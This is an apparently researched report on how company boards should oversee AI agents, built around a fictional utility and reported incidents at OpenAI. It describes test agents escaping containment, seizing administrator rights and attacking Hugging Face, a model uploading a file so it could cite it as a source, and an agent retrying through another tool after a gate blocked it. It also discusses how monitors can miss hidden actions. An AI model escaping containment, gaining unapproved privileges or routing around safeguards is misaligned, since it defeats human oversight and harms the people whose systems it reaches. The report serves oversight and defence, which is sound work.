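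One provision requires large developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The sharing requirement does not apply to an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

This channel would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI employee who noticed agents on the internet in late May could have used it, but a quarterly report might not have reached directors until after the attack in July. The channel is also meant for violations of the law and for substantial dangers arising from "catastrophic" risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In May, agents leaving notes for one another in a software store would hardly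 have seemed to pose a danger of that scale.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows much of California's approach, including on internal governance and internal use. Its duties begin in January 2027. Neither state's law applies to a company that only rents an agent from a developer, so the distributor has no duties under them.

The EU may soon test how far its law covers what developers do internally. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

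Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", which might describe this case because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in isolation. If the exemption applies, developers could have fewer duties under the Act while testing a model than after selling it, even though OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

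## When should a board be told, and what should it be shown?

The law mostly lets companies decide what to tell their boards, so the electricity distributor has to write its own rules. Directors should approve a few decisions before management acts, receive a regular report, and hear about certain events at once. These channels need different rules because a warning held for the quarterly report may arrive months late, and directors who are emailed about every alarm will soon stop reading the emails.

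New York's cyber security rule for financial firms (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Section 500.4*, as of December 2023) requires a firm's chief information security officer to report in writing to the senior governing body at least once a year. The officer must also report material problems in a "timely" way, but these reports may go to senior officers instead, so a firm can meet this second requirement without telling any director. The distributor's rules should name both the recipient and the deadline for urgent reports.

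### What the board should approve in advance

Directors first need to set limits on risk. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) recommends that boards agree their risk appetite with management, including which tasks agents may perform. Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox* suggests setting "no-go zones", such as unsupervised AI decisions about safety, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions in high-risk areas.

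A statement that the company has "a low appetite for AI risk" gives an engineer nothing to check. The distributor's directors could instead adopt limits that software can enforce:

- no agent may send commands to the circuit breakers;
- no agent may change the stop mechanism, the logs or the accounts of the people who administer them;
- an engineer must approve every change to a control-room login.

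The board should also decide whether any agent enters the highest tier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority over key decisions, including any expansion of an AI system's permissions. The distributor's directors are not technical experts, but it makes sense to tie their consent to permissions because one new permission can change an agent's tier. Their consent should list what the agent may do, and lapse after a year or when anyone adds a high-risk permission. Management should repeat its own review for each new version of the underlying model, but the board need not vote each time, since suppliers release new versions often.

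Directors also need to hear from someone other than the seller. APRA (2026), Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms in late 2025. It found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries and did not examine risks such as unpredictable behaviour closely enough. Before consenting, the distributor's board should see the worst outcome that the agent's permissions allow, the result of a stop drill, and the opinion of someone who neither chose the agent nor runs it.

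### Events that should reach a director at once

Managers can easily leave out an event when nobody is sure how serious it is. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, written for the US directors' association NACD, recommends documented thresholds so that companies do not overlook ambiguous failures. APRA also expects "clearly defined triggers". These would suit the distributor:

| Event | What counts | What does not |
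|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | The agent injures someone, cuts off a customer, exposes personal data, shuts staff out of the control room, or loses more money than a set limit | A wrongly closed office account that staff soon reopen |
| Loss of control | Staff cannot stop the agent at the first attempt, it acts outside its approved systems, or nobody can establish within an hour what it did | A request that the gate refuses |
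| Monitoring off or failed | The agent can act for more than a minute without a working monitor or log, even if staff discover this later | A failure during which the gate blocks every action |
| Unauthorised gain of privilege | The agent obtains a permission that nobody approved, whether or not it causes harm | A permission that it requests and does not get |
| Repeated near miss | Two near misses with the same cause within six months | A single near miss, which goes in the quarterly report |
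| Report to an authority | The company reports an incident, or considers reporting it and decides not to | Routine correspondence with a regulator |

The chair should hear about a critical incident within 12 hours, as the distributor's escalation path requires, and about any other event in the table within two working days.

Directors should be told when monitoring fails, even though a monitor can fail without anything bad happening. The 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit reporting company, shows why. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Equifax left a digital certificate expired for 19 months, so it could not see data leaving its network. Another 78 of its expired certificates were for monitoring business-critical domains. When staff renewed the first certificate, they noticed suspicious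 traffic at once, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018).

The attackers first reached sensitive data in May 2017, more than a year after the certificate expired. A rule about failed monitoring would have left plenty of time for repairs, but only if somebody had noticed the failure. The distributor therefore needs to test its monitor regularly instead of assuming that no alarms means no problems.

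The board should be notified when an agent gains privileges, before any harm occurs, because those privileges can increase the effect of everything the agent does next. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator rights over the software store about two weeks before they entered Hugging Face.

The limit for near misses has a precedent in finance. FMA's *DORA*, a page by Austria's financial regulator, explains that under the EU's DORA rules, incidents with the same root cause may count together as a major incident if they have occurred at least twice in six months. A second near miss with the same cause suggests that the first repair did not work. Managers could avoid the rule by saying that two similar events had different causes, so the distributor should let its internal auditors decide whether the causes match.

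The last rule covers decisions not to report, because they often depend on judgement, as OpenAI's decision about RubyGems did. If management has interpreted an unclear law in the company's favour, directors should know.

These rules would have required OpenAI to notify its board in late May, when agents reached the internet without permission, and again during the July outage, when responders learned that someone had taken administrator control of the store. Both events came before the attack on Hugging Face. This is a weak test because the rules were written after the events. The May notice would also have depended on the internal team recognising what it had seen, and directors might still have accepted an assurance that everything was under control.

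### Would early notice overwhelm the directors?

The distributor's monitor raises about 360 false alarms a quarter, but none would reach the board, because the rules apply only to confirmed events. A harmful access change happens about once every 250 days, so the rule on actual harm would rarely apply. The other rules might add a few notices a year.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, counts about a dozen incidents of concerning behaviour by OpenAI's models, the most known at any developer. Even there, a dozen notices would not overwhelm a board committee, though the count excludes undiscovered or undisclosed incidents. If the distributor's agent produced two notices a month, directors should ask whether to keep it running before they consider raising the thresholds.

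The risk of drawing directors into management is more serious. A director who phones the control room during an incident distracts the people dealing with it. Directors who make operational decisions also find it harder to judge those decisions afterwards. Directors could rarely help with containment anyway. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours. A chair who heard after 12 hours would have had little to contribute.

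Directors can usefully decide whether the executive who approved the agent should lead the investigation, whether to hire outsiders, and what must change before the agent returns to service. Each notice should state whether the board needs to make a decision, and most notices should not require one. Rehearsals help boards handle the urgent notices. Participants in a roundtable held by APRA and ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, concluded that boards and executives now need to ask whether their firms can make decisions when incidents unfold faster.

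Companies usually limit the burden by telling the chair or a committee first. Equifax did something similar, as Hendry (2017), in *How the Equifax hack happened, according to its CEO*, shows by reproducing the testimony of its former chief executive, Richard Smith:

| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July | Security staff notice suspicious traffic |
| 31 July | Smith hears about it |
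| 2 August | Equifax hires outside investigators and contacts the FBI |
| 15 August | Smith learns that thieves have probably taken personal data |
| 22 August | Smith tells the board's lead director |
| 24–25 August | The full board hears |
| 7 September | Equifax tells the public |

Telling one director first added only two or three days. The longer delay was the 24 days between the first suspicious traffic and the call to the lead director. Smith testified that on 31 July he did not know of any stolen personal data, so uncertainty explains part of that delay, but not the week after 15 August. A rule that linked board notices to contact with the authorities would have brought the call forward by 20 days.

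Smith was also the chairman of Equifax, so a rule to "tell the chair" would have been useless. He already knew, and he was the executive the board was supposed to supervise. If the distributor's chair is an executive, notices should go to the lead independent director or the head of a committee. That person could also withhold bad news, so the full board should hear about a critical incident within 48 hours, and the company secretary should list every notice in the next quarterly report.

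Telling Equifax's board earlier would not have reduced the theft, which ended on 30 July, but it might have improved the response. The House committee found that the company was unprepared to help consumers and that its website and call centres were immediately overwhelmed. It is unclear whether directors would have used three more weeks to fix this.

Early notices will contain mistakes and gaps. OpenAI now accepts this even in public. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it publishes reports about its models' misbehaviour before it has fully corrected the problem, instead of waiting to collect several cases. A private notice to a director can go out at least as early, provided it separates what staff know from what they are still checking.

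### A sample notification

DORA requires a board notice to cover the incident's effects, the response and new controls, which is a good start. An article on Mondaq lists further questions a board report should answer: what happened, who is affected, what data is at risk, who can shut the system down, and what the company must disclose.

This one-page notice covers the night the distributor's agent locked out three engineers. The executive sends it after phoning the chair. All names, dates and figures are invented.

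| **Notice to the board** | **Wednesday 9 September, 08:15** |
|---|---|
| To | Chair of the board; chair of the risk committee. Copies to the company secretary and the head of internal audit |
| Reason for notice | The agent shut staff out of the control room, and we intend to report this to the authorities |
| What happened | At 02:10 the agent misread a work order and closed 14 accounts in 40 seconds, including those of three control engineers. The gate blocked its next request. The agent tried again through a contractor's tool, and the gate blocked that too. The engineer on duty stopped the agent at 02:13 |
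| Effect | No customer lost power. The three engineers lost their normal access for up to 16 minutes. During a storm, this could have prolonged a blackout |
| Data at risk | We have found no sign of a leak, but are still checking the contractor's tool |
| Current state | The agent is off, and staff are managing accounts by hand. Any duty engineer can stop it. A restart needs two people, including one from outside my team |
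| What we do not know | Why the agent tried a second route; whether the other 11 closures were correct; how many staff records contain the same error |
| Earlier warnings | On 21 July the agent closed a planner's account because of a similar error. We corrected that record but did not check the others |
| Reports to authorities | We will send the early warning before 02:13 tomorrow |
| New controls | An engineer will have to approve more than five account closures in ten minutes. We will check all staff records before any restart |
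| Decision needed | None today. By Friday, please decide who should lead the investigation, because I approved this agent |
| Next update | 18:00 today |

The row on earlier warnings may be the most useful one to a director, but an executive may be tempted to omit it because it may also be the most embarrassing, and a fixed form makes that harder. Sending a copy to internal audit also lets someone outside the executive's team check the account against the logs.

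### What the regular report should measure

The AICD guide recommends that the board and management agree on the measures and on how often to report them, in language free of unnecessary technical terms. Quarterly reports seem reasonable for a highest-tier agent. Corporate Board Member suggests starting with a register that gives each agent's owner, risks, tier and capabilities. The rest of the report should show whether the controls work:

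| Measure | Definition or formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the register | Running agents with an entry and a named owner ÷ all running agents found | A scan can miss agents inside suppliers' products |
| Permissions held | A list of powers that could harm a critical system, with any unused for 90 days | A bare count gives a dangerous permission the same weight as a minor one |
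| Share of activity monitored | Consequential actions checked ÷ consequential actions in a separate system's record | A high average can hide one unmonitored agent |
| Time to detect | Time of first alarm or staff report − time the problem began | It leaves out problems that nobody has found |
| Time to contain | Time the agent lost the ability to do further harm − time of first alarm or staff report | A fast response can follow a very late alarm |
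| Alarms left unreviewed | Alarms past their review deadline ÷ alarms raised | Staff can close an alarm without reading it |
| Exceptions granted | Waivers of a control still in force, with owner and expiry date | A fall may mean that managers relaxed the rule itself |
| Near misses | Number, and number per 10,000 actions | A rise may mean that staff report more of them |
| Stop drills | Time from the stop command to the agent's last action | Announced daytime drills make the company look faster than it is |
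| Findings of independent assurance | Open findings by severity, and those past their deadline | Managers may have chosen what the reviewers examined |

The share of activity monitored is especially easy to misread. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a quarter, and its one highest-tier agent takes 10,000 of them. If the company monitors every agent except that one, it can report 99% coverage. Directors therefore need a separate figure for each highest-tier agent. The total number of actions should also come from the systems the agent changes. If it came from the monitor's own log, actions that bypassed the monitor would be missing from both the monitored count and the total.

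Averages can distort detection times too. If a company finds three incidents after one, two and three minutes, the mean is two minutes. If it then discovers a fourth that began 210 days earlier, the mean rises to more than 52 days, although finding the old incident was an improvement. The median rises only to two and a half minutes, so it barely reflects the old incident. It is better to show the median and the longest time together, and explain how staff found the slowest case.

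A falling number of alarms has at least two explanations. The agent may be behaving better, or the monitor may be catching less. Staff can find out by planting improper but harmless requests and counting how many the monitor flags. The share it flags gives an estimate of its detection rate, and so of the true number of improper actions:

estimated total = improper actions found ÷ detection rate

For example, a monitor might find 19 improper changes in the spring and 15 in the summer. If it flagged 95% of the planted requests in the spring but only 60% in the summer, the estimated totals are 20 and 25, so the real number probably rose even though the reported number fell. These estimates assume that real improper changes are about as easy to detect as planted ones, which may be optimistic if an agent is trying to hide them.

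### A sample quarterly table

These invented figures cover the distributor's agent for two quarters:

| Measure | April–June | July–September | Board's limit | Management's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the register | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | All | The contractor's scheduling tool now contains an agent |
| High-risk permissions (unused) | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | None unused | No change |
| Access changes monitored | 36,400 of 36,400 (100%) | 36,200 of 36,800 (98.4%) | 100% | A nightly batch job skipped the gate for 19 days |
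| Alarms raised | 364 | 205 | None set | We changed the monitor's settings in July |
| Planted requests flagged | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | At least 18 | We are reviewing the new settings |
| Alarms past review deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | On target |
| Time to detect, median (longest) | No incidents | 6 minutes (19 days) | 5 minutes | The longest was the batch job |
| Longest time to contain | No incidents | 3 hours | 10 minutes | Staff needed 3 hours to reroute the batch job |
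| Exceptions in force | 1 | 4 | None over 90 days old | The oldest is 60 days old |
| Near misses | 0 | 1 | None set | A planner lost access on 21 July |
| Stop drills within two minutes | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | All | Both took place on weekday mornings |
| Open audit findings (overdue) | 2 (0) | 5 (0) | None overdue | One concerns the batch job |
| Immediate notices to the board | 0 | 2 | None set | Batch job, 14 August; lockout, 9 September |

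Management could truthfully open its presentation with 44% fewer alarms, no overdue reviews and two successful drills, but that would make the quarter look better than the planted requests suggest. With only twenty tests, the detection rate for the summer could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and even the top of that range is below the board's limit. The new settings probably reduced false alarms by making the monitor miss more real problems.

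Directors should also ask why an engineer created a batch job that skipped the gate. If the gate was too slow for routine work, somebody will probably look for another way around it. Directors should be suspicious of the zero near misses in the spring and ask whether staff knew how to report one. They could also ask for the next stop drill to be held at night, when the real incident happened.

### How warnings get lost on the way up

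Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. A spokesperson said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Nothing public shows whether any director heard about the emails.

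This warning reached people who had the power to act but also had a release date to meet. Blue Bell's managers knew about the listeria tests too, and Boeing's chief executive chose what its directors heard about safety. Executives who are responsible for both meeting a project's deadline and reporting its risks may tell the board mainly about the deadline.

Information can also be lost without anyone deciding to hide it. If doubtful warnings must go through four people and each forwards four out of five, only about 41% reach the board. Summaries remove further detail. For example, an engineer might write that the monitor missed eight of 20 planted requests, a manager might shorten this to "detection needs tuning", and the board might see only a yellow light on a slide.

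### Reporting lines that bypass the agent's operators

An internal audit function can give the board a second source of information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the Three Lines Model, a common arrangement that divides responsibility much as the EU's code of practice does. Under this model, internal auditors report directly to the board, so they could tell directors, for example, that management had never implemented part of an approved safety framework.

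Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and one that found IT audits can improve information security. This evidence is encouraging, but the studies do not test audits of AI agents, and well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. Schuett also warns that auditors slow work down, may lack the necessary skills, and can come under management's influence. The distributor's board can reduce that influence if it, rather than management, appoints the head of audit, sets their pay and decides whether to dismiss them.

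Skills may be the harder problem. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the expertise and tools to assess AI, particularly agents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. It also distinguishes between auditing a model's behaviour, the systems around it, and the company's governance. The distributor would gain most from auditing the surrounding systems, such as logs, access controls and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for this, and their findings stay valid longer than the results of model tests.

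An annual audit could have missed the distributor's batch job for most of a year. A program that compares the gate's log with the access system's record every night could have found it the next day, if the auditors received its results directly. This requires auditors to have access to the raw records, which is itself a security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, so that only a few see the most sensitive material.

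Staff also need a protected way to reach the board. Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers because it is independent of management but can keep sensitive information inside the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends formal ways to register dissent. A channel that leads only to executives offers little to employees whose warnings those executives have already rejected.

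The distributor could require that when management rejects a written safety warning about a highest-tier agent, the warning and the reasons for rejecting it go to the board's risk committee within a week. The employee who wrote the warning would not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing or prove that harm was likely. Some people would use the rule to reopen arguments they had lost, but reading a few pages a month would not overburden the committee. Managers might also take more care over their reasons if they knew that directors would read them.

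Outside reviewers can check what management and the internal auditors tell the board. The AICD guide suggests that large organisations periodically bring in an independent expert, though it warns against relying on outsiders too much. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for a board committee to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Directors can then compare the reports and ask about any differences.

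A board that wants an independent answer should commission the reviewer itself, choose the questions and the period covered, and receive the full findings when management does. OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation, and the missed warning in May fell outside it. The distributor's directors could avoid a similar gap by asking the reviewer to start from the day the agent was switched on and to interview the engineers without their managers in the room.

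## How have companies arranged board oversight of AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body outside the executive team some power over how the company handles dangerous models. The one at OpenAI can halt a release and has formally asked for a delay twice. But most of the published rules cover the release of new models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. In one recent survey of executives at other large companies, nearly all said their board was formally responsible for AI risk. It is much less certain whether this makes incidents rarer.

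### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. Each has its own board, and most directors sit on both. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

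In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. The memorandum that it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the committee's position:

- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
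- Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend that board's meetings and receives the information that its directors receive.
- When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee uses its power well.

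### Who decides about a new model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, describes how a decision reaches the committee:

1. Staff test a model and report on what it can do. If it could contribute to severe harm, they also report on the planned safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
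4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which has no power to block them. The company records the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, so there would be some record if an executive overruled the group.

The framework covers "significant" agents that only OpenAI's staff use if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. This test is based on capability, not privilege, so the framework might not apply if OpenAI gave an ordinary agent administrator rights over its software store.

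OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around the controls on it.

OpenAI's practice has gone beyond both documents since the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find weaknesses first.

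In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. It restarted the run on 28 August and later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI presents these as its own decisions, so they are not known uses of the committee's power. It adds that decisions about safeguards "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, wording that leaves staff a lot of discretion over what to send up.

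### What must the committee be told?

OpenAI's rules give the committee several ways to obtain information. None of them would reliably have brought it the warning of May 2026, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet:

| Rule | Would the committee have heard in May? |
|---|---|
| Leadership briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases | Probably not, because the models were still in training |
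| Its chair receives what the company's directors receive | Only if somebody had told those directors |
| It can require reports from leadership | Only if it had known what to ask for |
| The incident response plan notifies "appropriate internal teams" | The published summary does not mention the committee |

The chair's right to information depends on what executives choose to tell the company's board. If they tell no director about an incident, the chair has no right to information about it. The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to present any material change in the framework's text to the committee, but the committee may not hear about an agent that escapes from a test.

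The full response plan and the contract behind the committee's approval right are not public, and either may contain a stricter rule. OpenAI's newer arrangement for disclosing misbehaviour by its models doesn't show whether one does. Under that arrangement, researchers report to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In September 2026, OpenAI used it to disclose an incident from October 2025, in which a model that couldn't find the information it needed for a test uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file as a source.

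Even a well-informed committee needs time and staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to help supervise the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit has the power to stop a release.

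The committee gained a specialist in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a research organisation in the same field. He votes only on the nonprofit's board, so his appointment appears to meet OpenAI's promise of a second director who does not also sit on the company's board. Christiano also advises the US government body that evaluates frontier models, but has to stay out of its work on OpenAI and on model evaluations. He can probably question a technical report more closely than most directors can, but one more part-time member is not a substitute for staff.

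It is also unclear how many people produce the reports that the committee reads. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

On 16 November, just over a year after the memorandum, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its tests. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, not a breach of the memorandum, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The state's figure is far higher than the press count of about a dozen cited earlier, presumably because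 the two use different definitions. If 80 is closer to the truth, directors without staff would struggle to follow up on even a short notice about each incident.

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic has an ordinary board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. One recent member is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

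The company's rules for severe risks are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, this policy required a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve decisions about training and releasing models, and to tell the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk. The duty to notify directors depended on a breach of the policy, but an agent can do harm without anyone breaching a policy, as the distributor's agent did when it misread a work order.

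In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The old version required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the model was safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic replaced this requirement with more flexible responses. One executive argued that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to keep such a promise while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under a later revision, the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

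This makes the directors' judgement more important, because a flexible policy depends on their willingness to refuse in cases that a fixed trigger would mostly have decided for them. Anthropic may judge that the risk from the whole industry is too high, but that the marginal risk, the part its own model would add, is small because other developers have similar models. If a decision to proceed rests partly on that argument, the new policy requires approval from both the board and the Trust, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The requirement seems well placed, since a company can easily accept such an argument when a release would also make it money.

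The Trust gained further powers in April. Anthropic must now brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust may also request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of all its deployed models, and may approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. It can therefore turn down a reviewer with a conflict of interest, though it has less control than if it chose the reviewers itself. As of May 2026, Anthropic's log of changes to the policy contained no record of the Trust using these powers.

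This system covers internal agents, at least in practice, since the Risk Report of August 2026 examined how Anthropic monitors the agents its own staff use. But the log refers only to regular briefings for the trustees and contains no rule for urgent notices.

The February change has drawn strong criticism. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports that the statement's criticism is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the dropped commitment to pause. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

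Anthropic's best answer is probably its February argument that a developer that stops alone merely falls behind less careful ones. Its chief executive has since proposed an industry-wide slowdown, which fits that view. The critics can reply that a promise the company drops when competition increases offers no protection when it matters most. Both points are reasonable, and a list of signatures is not enough to settle the question. A case in which the board or the Trust refused something management wanted would be better evidence.

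### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers have left these decisions mainly to management. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, internal governance bodies review the safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

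Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to release a model, and the framework as a whole is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Under Meta's framework from the same month, the company will stop developing a model if it finds a critical risk that it cannot reduce, and senior managers make that assessment.

All three companies can therefore stop a model, but under those versions of the documents, the parent company's directors had no specific vote on it. Companies revise these documents often, so the current ones may differ. Leaving the decision to managers makes some sense because they understand the models better than directors do and can act the same day, but it also means that the people who judge the risk usually work for the people who want the product.

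### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

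There is too little public evidence to tell who is right, and each side could be partly right. A company that gives evaluators access still has secrets to protect, and a researcher can break a rule while passing on something the evaluator needs to know. But the effect on everyone else may be the same either way. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the committee will hear less from the staff most likely to notice a problem.

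OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels for staff to raise concerns. Any OpenAI employee may report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. In early 2026, it also let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who aren't sure enough to make an accusation.

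People will use a channel only if they believe it is safe, and a written promise alone is not enough to convince them. The electricity distributor could require its board's risk committee to see the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has raised a written safety warning or works with outside reviewers. This rule would sometimes delay a justified dismissal, but it would stop executives criticised in a warning from deciding alone what happens to the person who wrote it.

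### Outside auditors by the end of December

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the White House they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft is not on the list. The commitments are voluntary, and the deadline puts the September 2026 accord into effect.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing auditors. A company could therefore choose an auditor before anyone has decided what the auditor should check, and an early contract might cover too little.

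OpenAI has already signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the agreements to its commitments under the accord. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest training run of one type. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

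Apollo's terms, reproduced by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how much independence such an assessor gets. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms improve on those of METR's earlier pilot review, in which the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

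The rule on staff interviews is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule suits a study of models better than an inquiry into management, because accounts of who ignored a warning often come from conversations. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

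thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also notes that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer placements to follow.

Apollo and METR investigate research questions about models, whereas an auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules, for example whether every tool-using agent has a working monitor. The Safety and Security Committee needs findings from both.

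### What a survey of 3,221 executives found

The most recent large survey of other companies comes from IBM. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives between 14 and 24 September 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, and Gibson (2026), in *AI agents are testing corporate governance*, report the main answers:

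| Answer | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| The board has formal responsibility for AI risk | 98% |
| An AI incident reached the board or senior leadership in the past year | 80% |
| The organisation changed its AI governance policy in response | 40% of those with an incident |
| Governance is designed to scale as the company uses more agents | 37% |
| The board has reviewed an estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance | 37% |
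| The organisation runs AI agents in production | 35% |
| The board has a dedicated AI committee | 26% |
| The organisation continuously monitors AI risk from outside suppliers | 21% |

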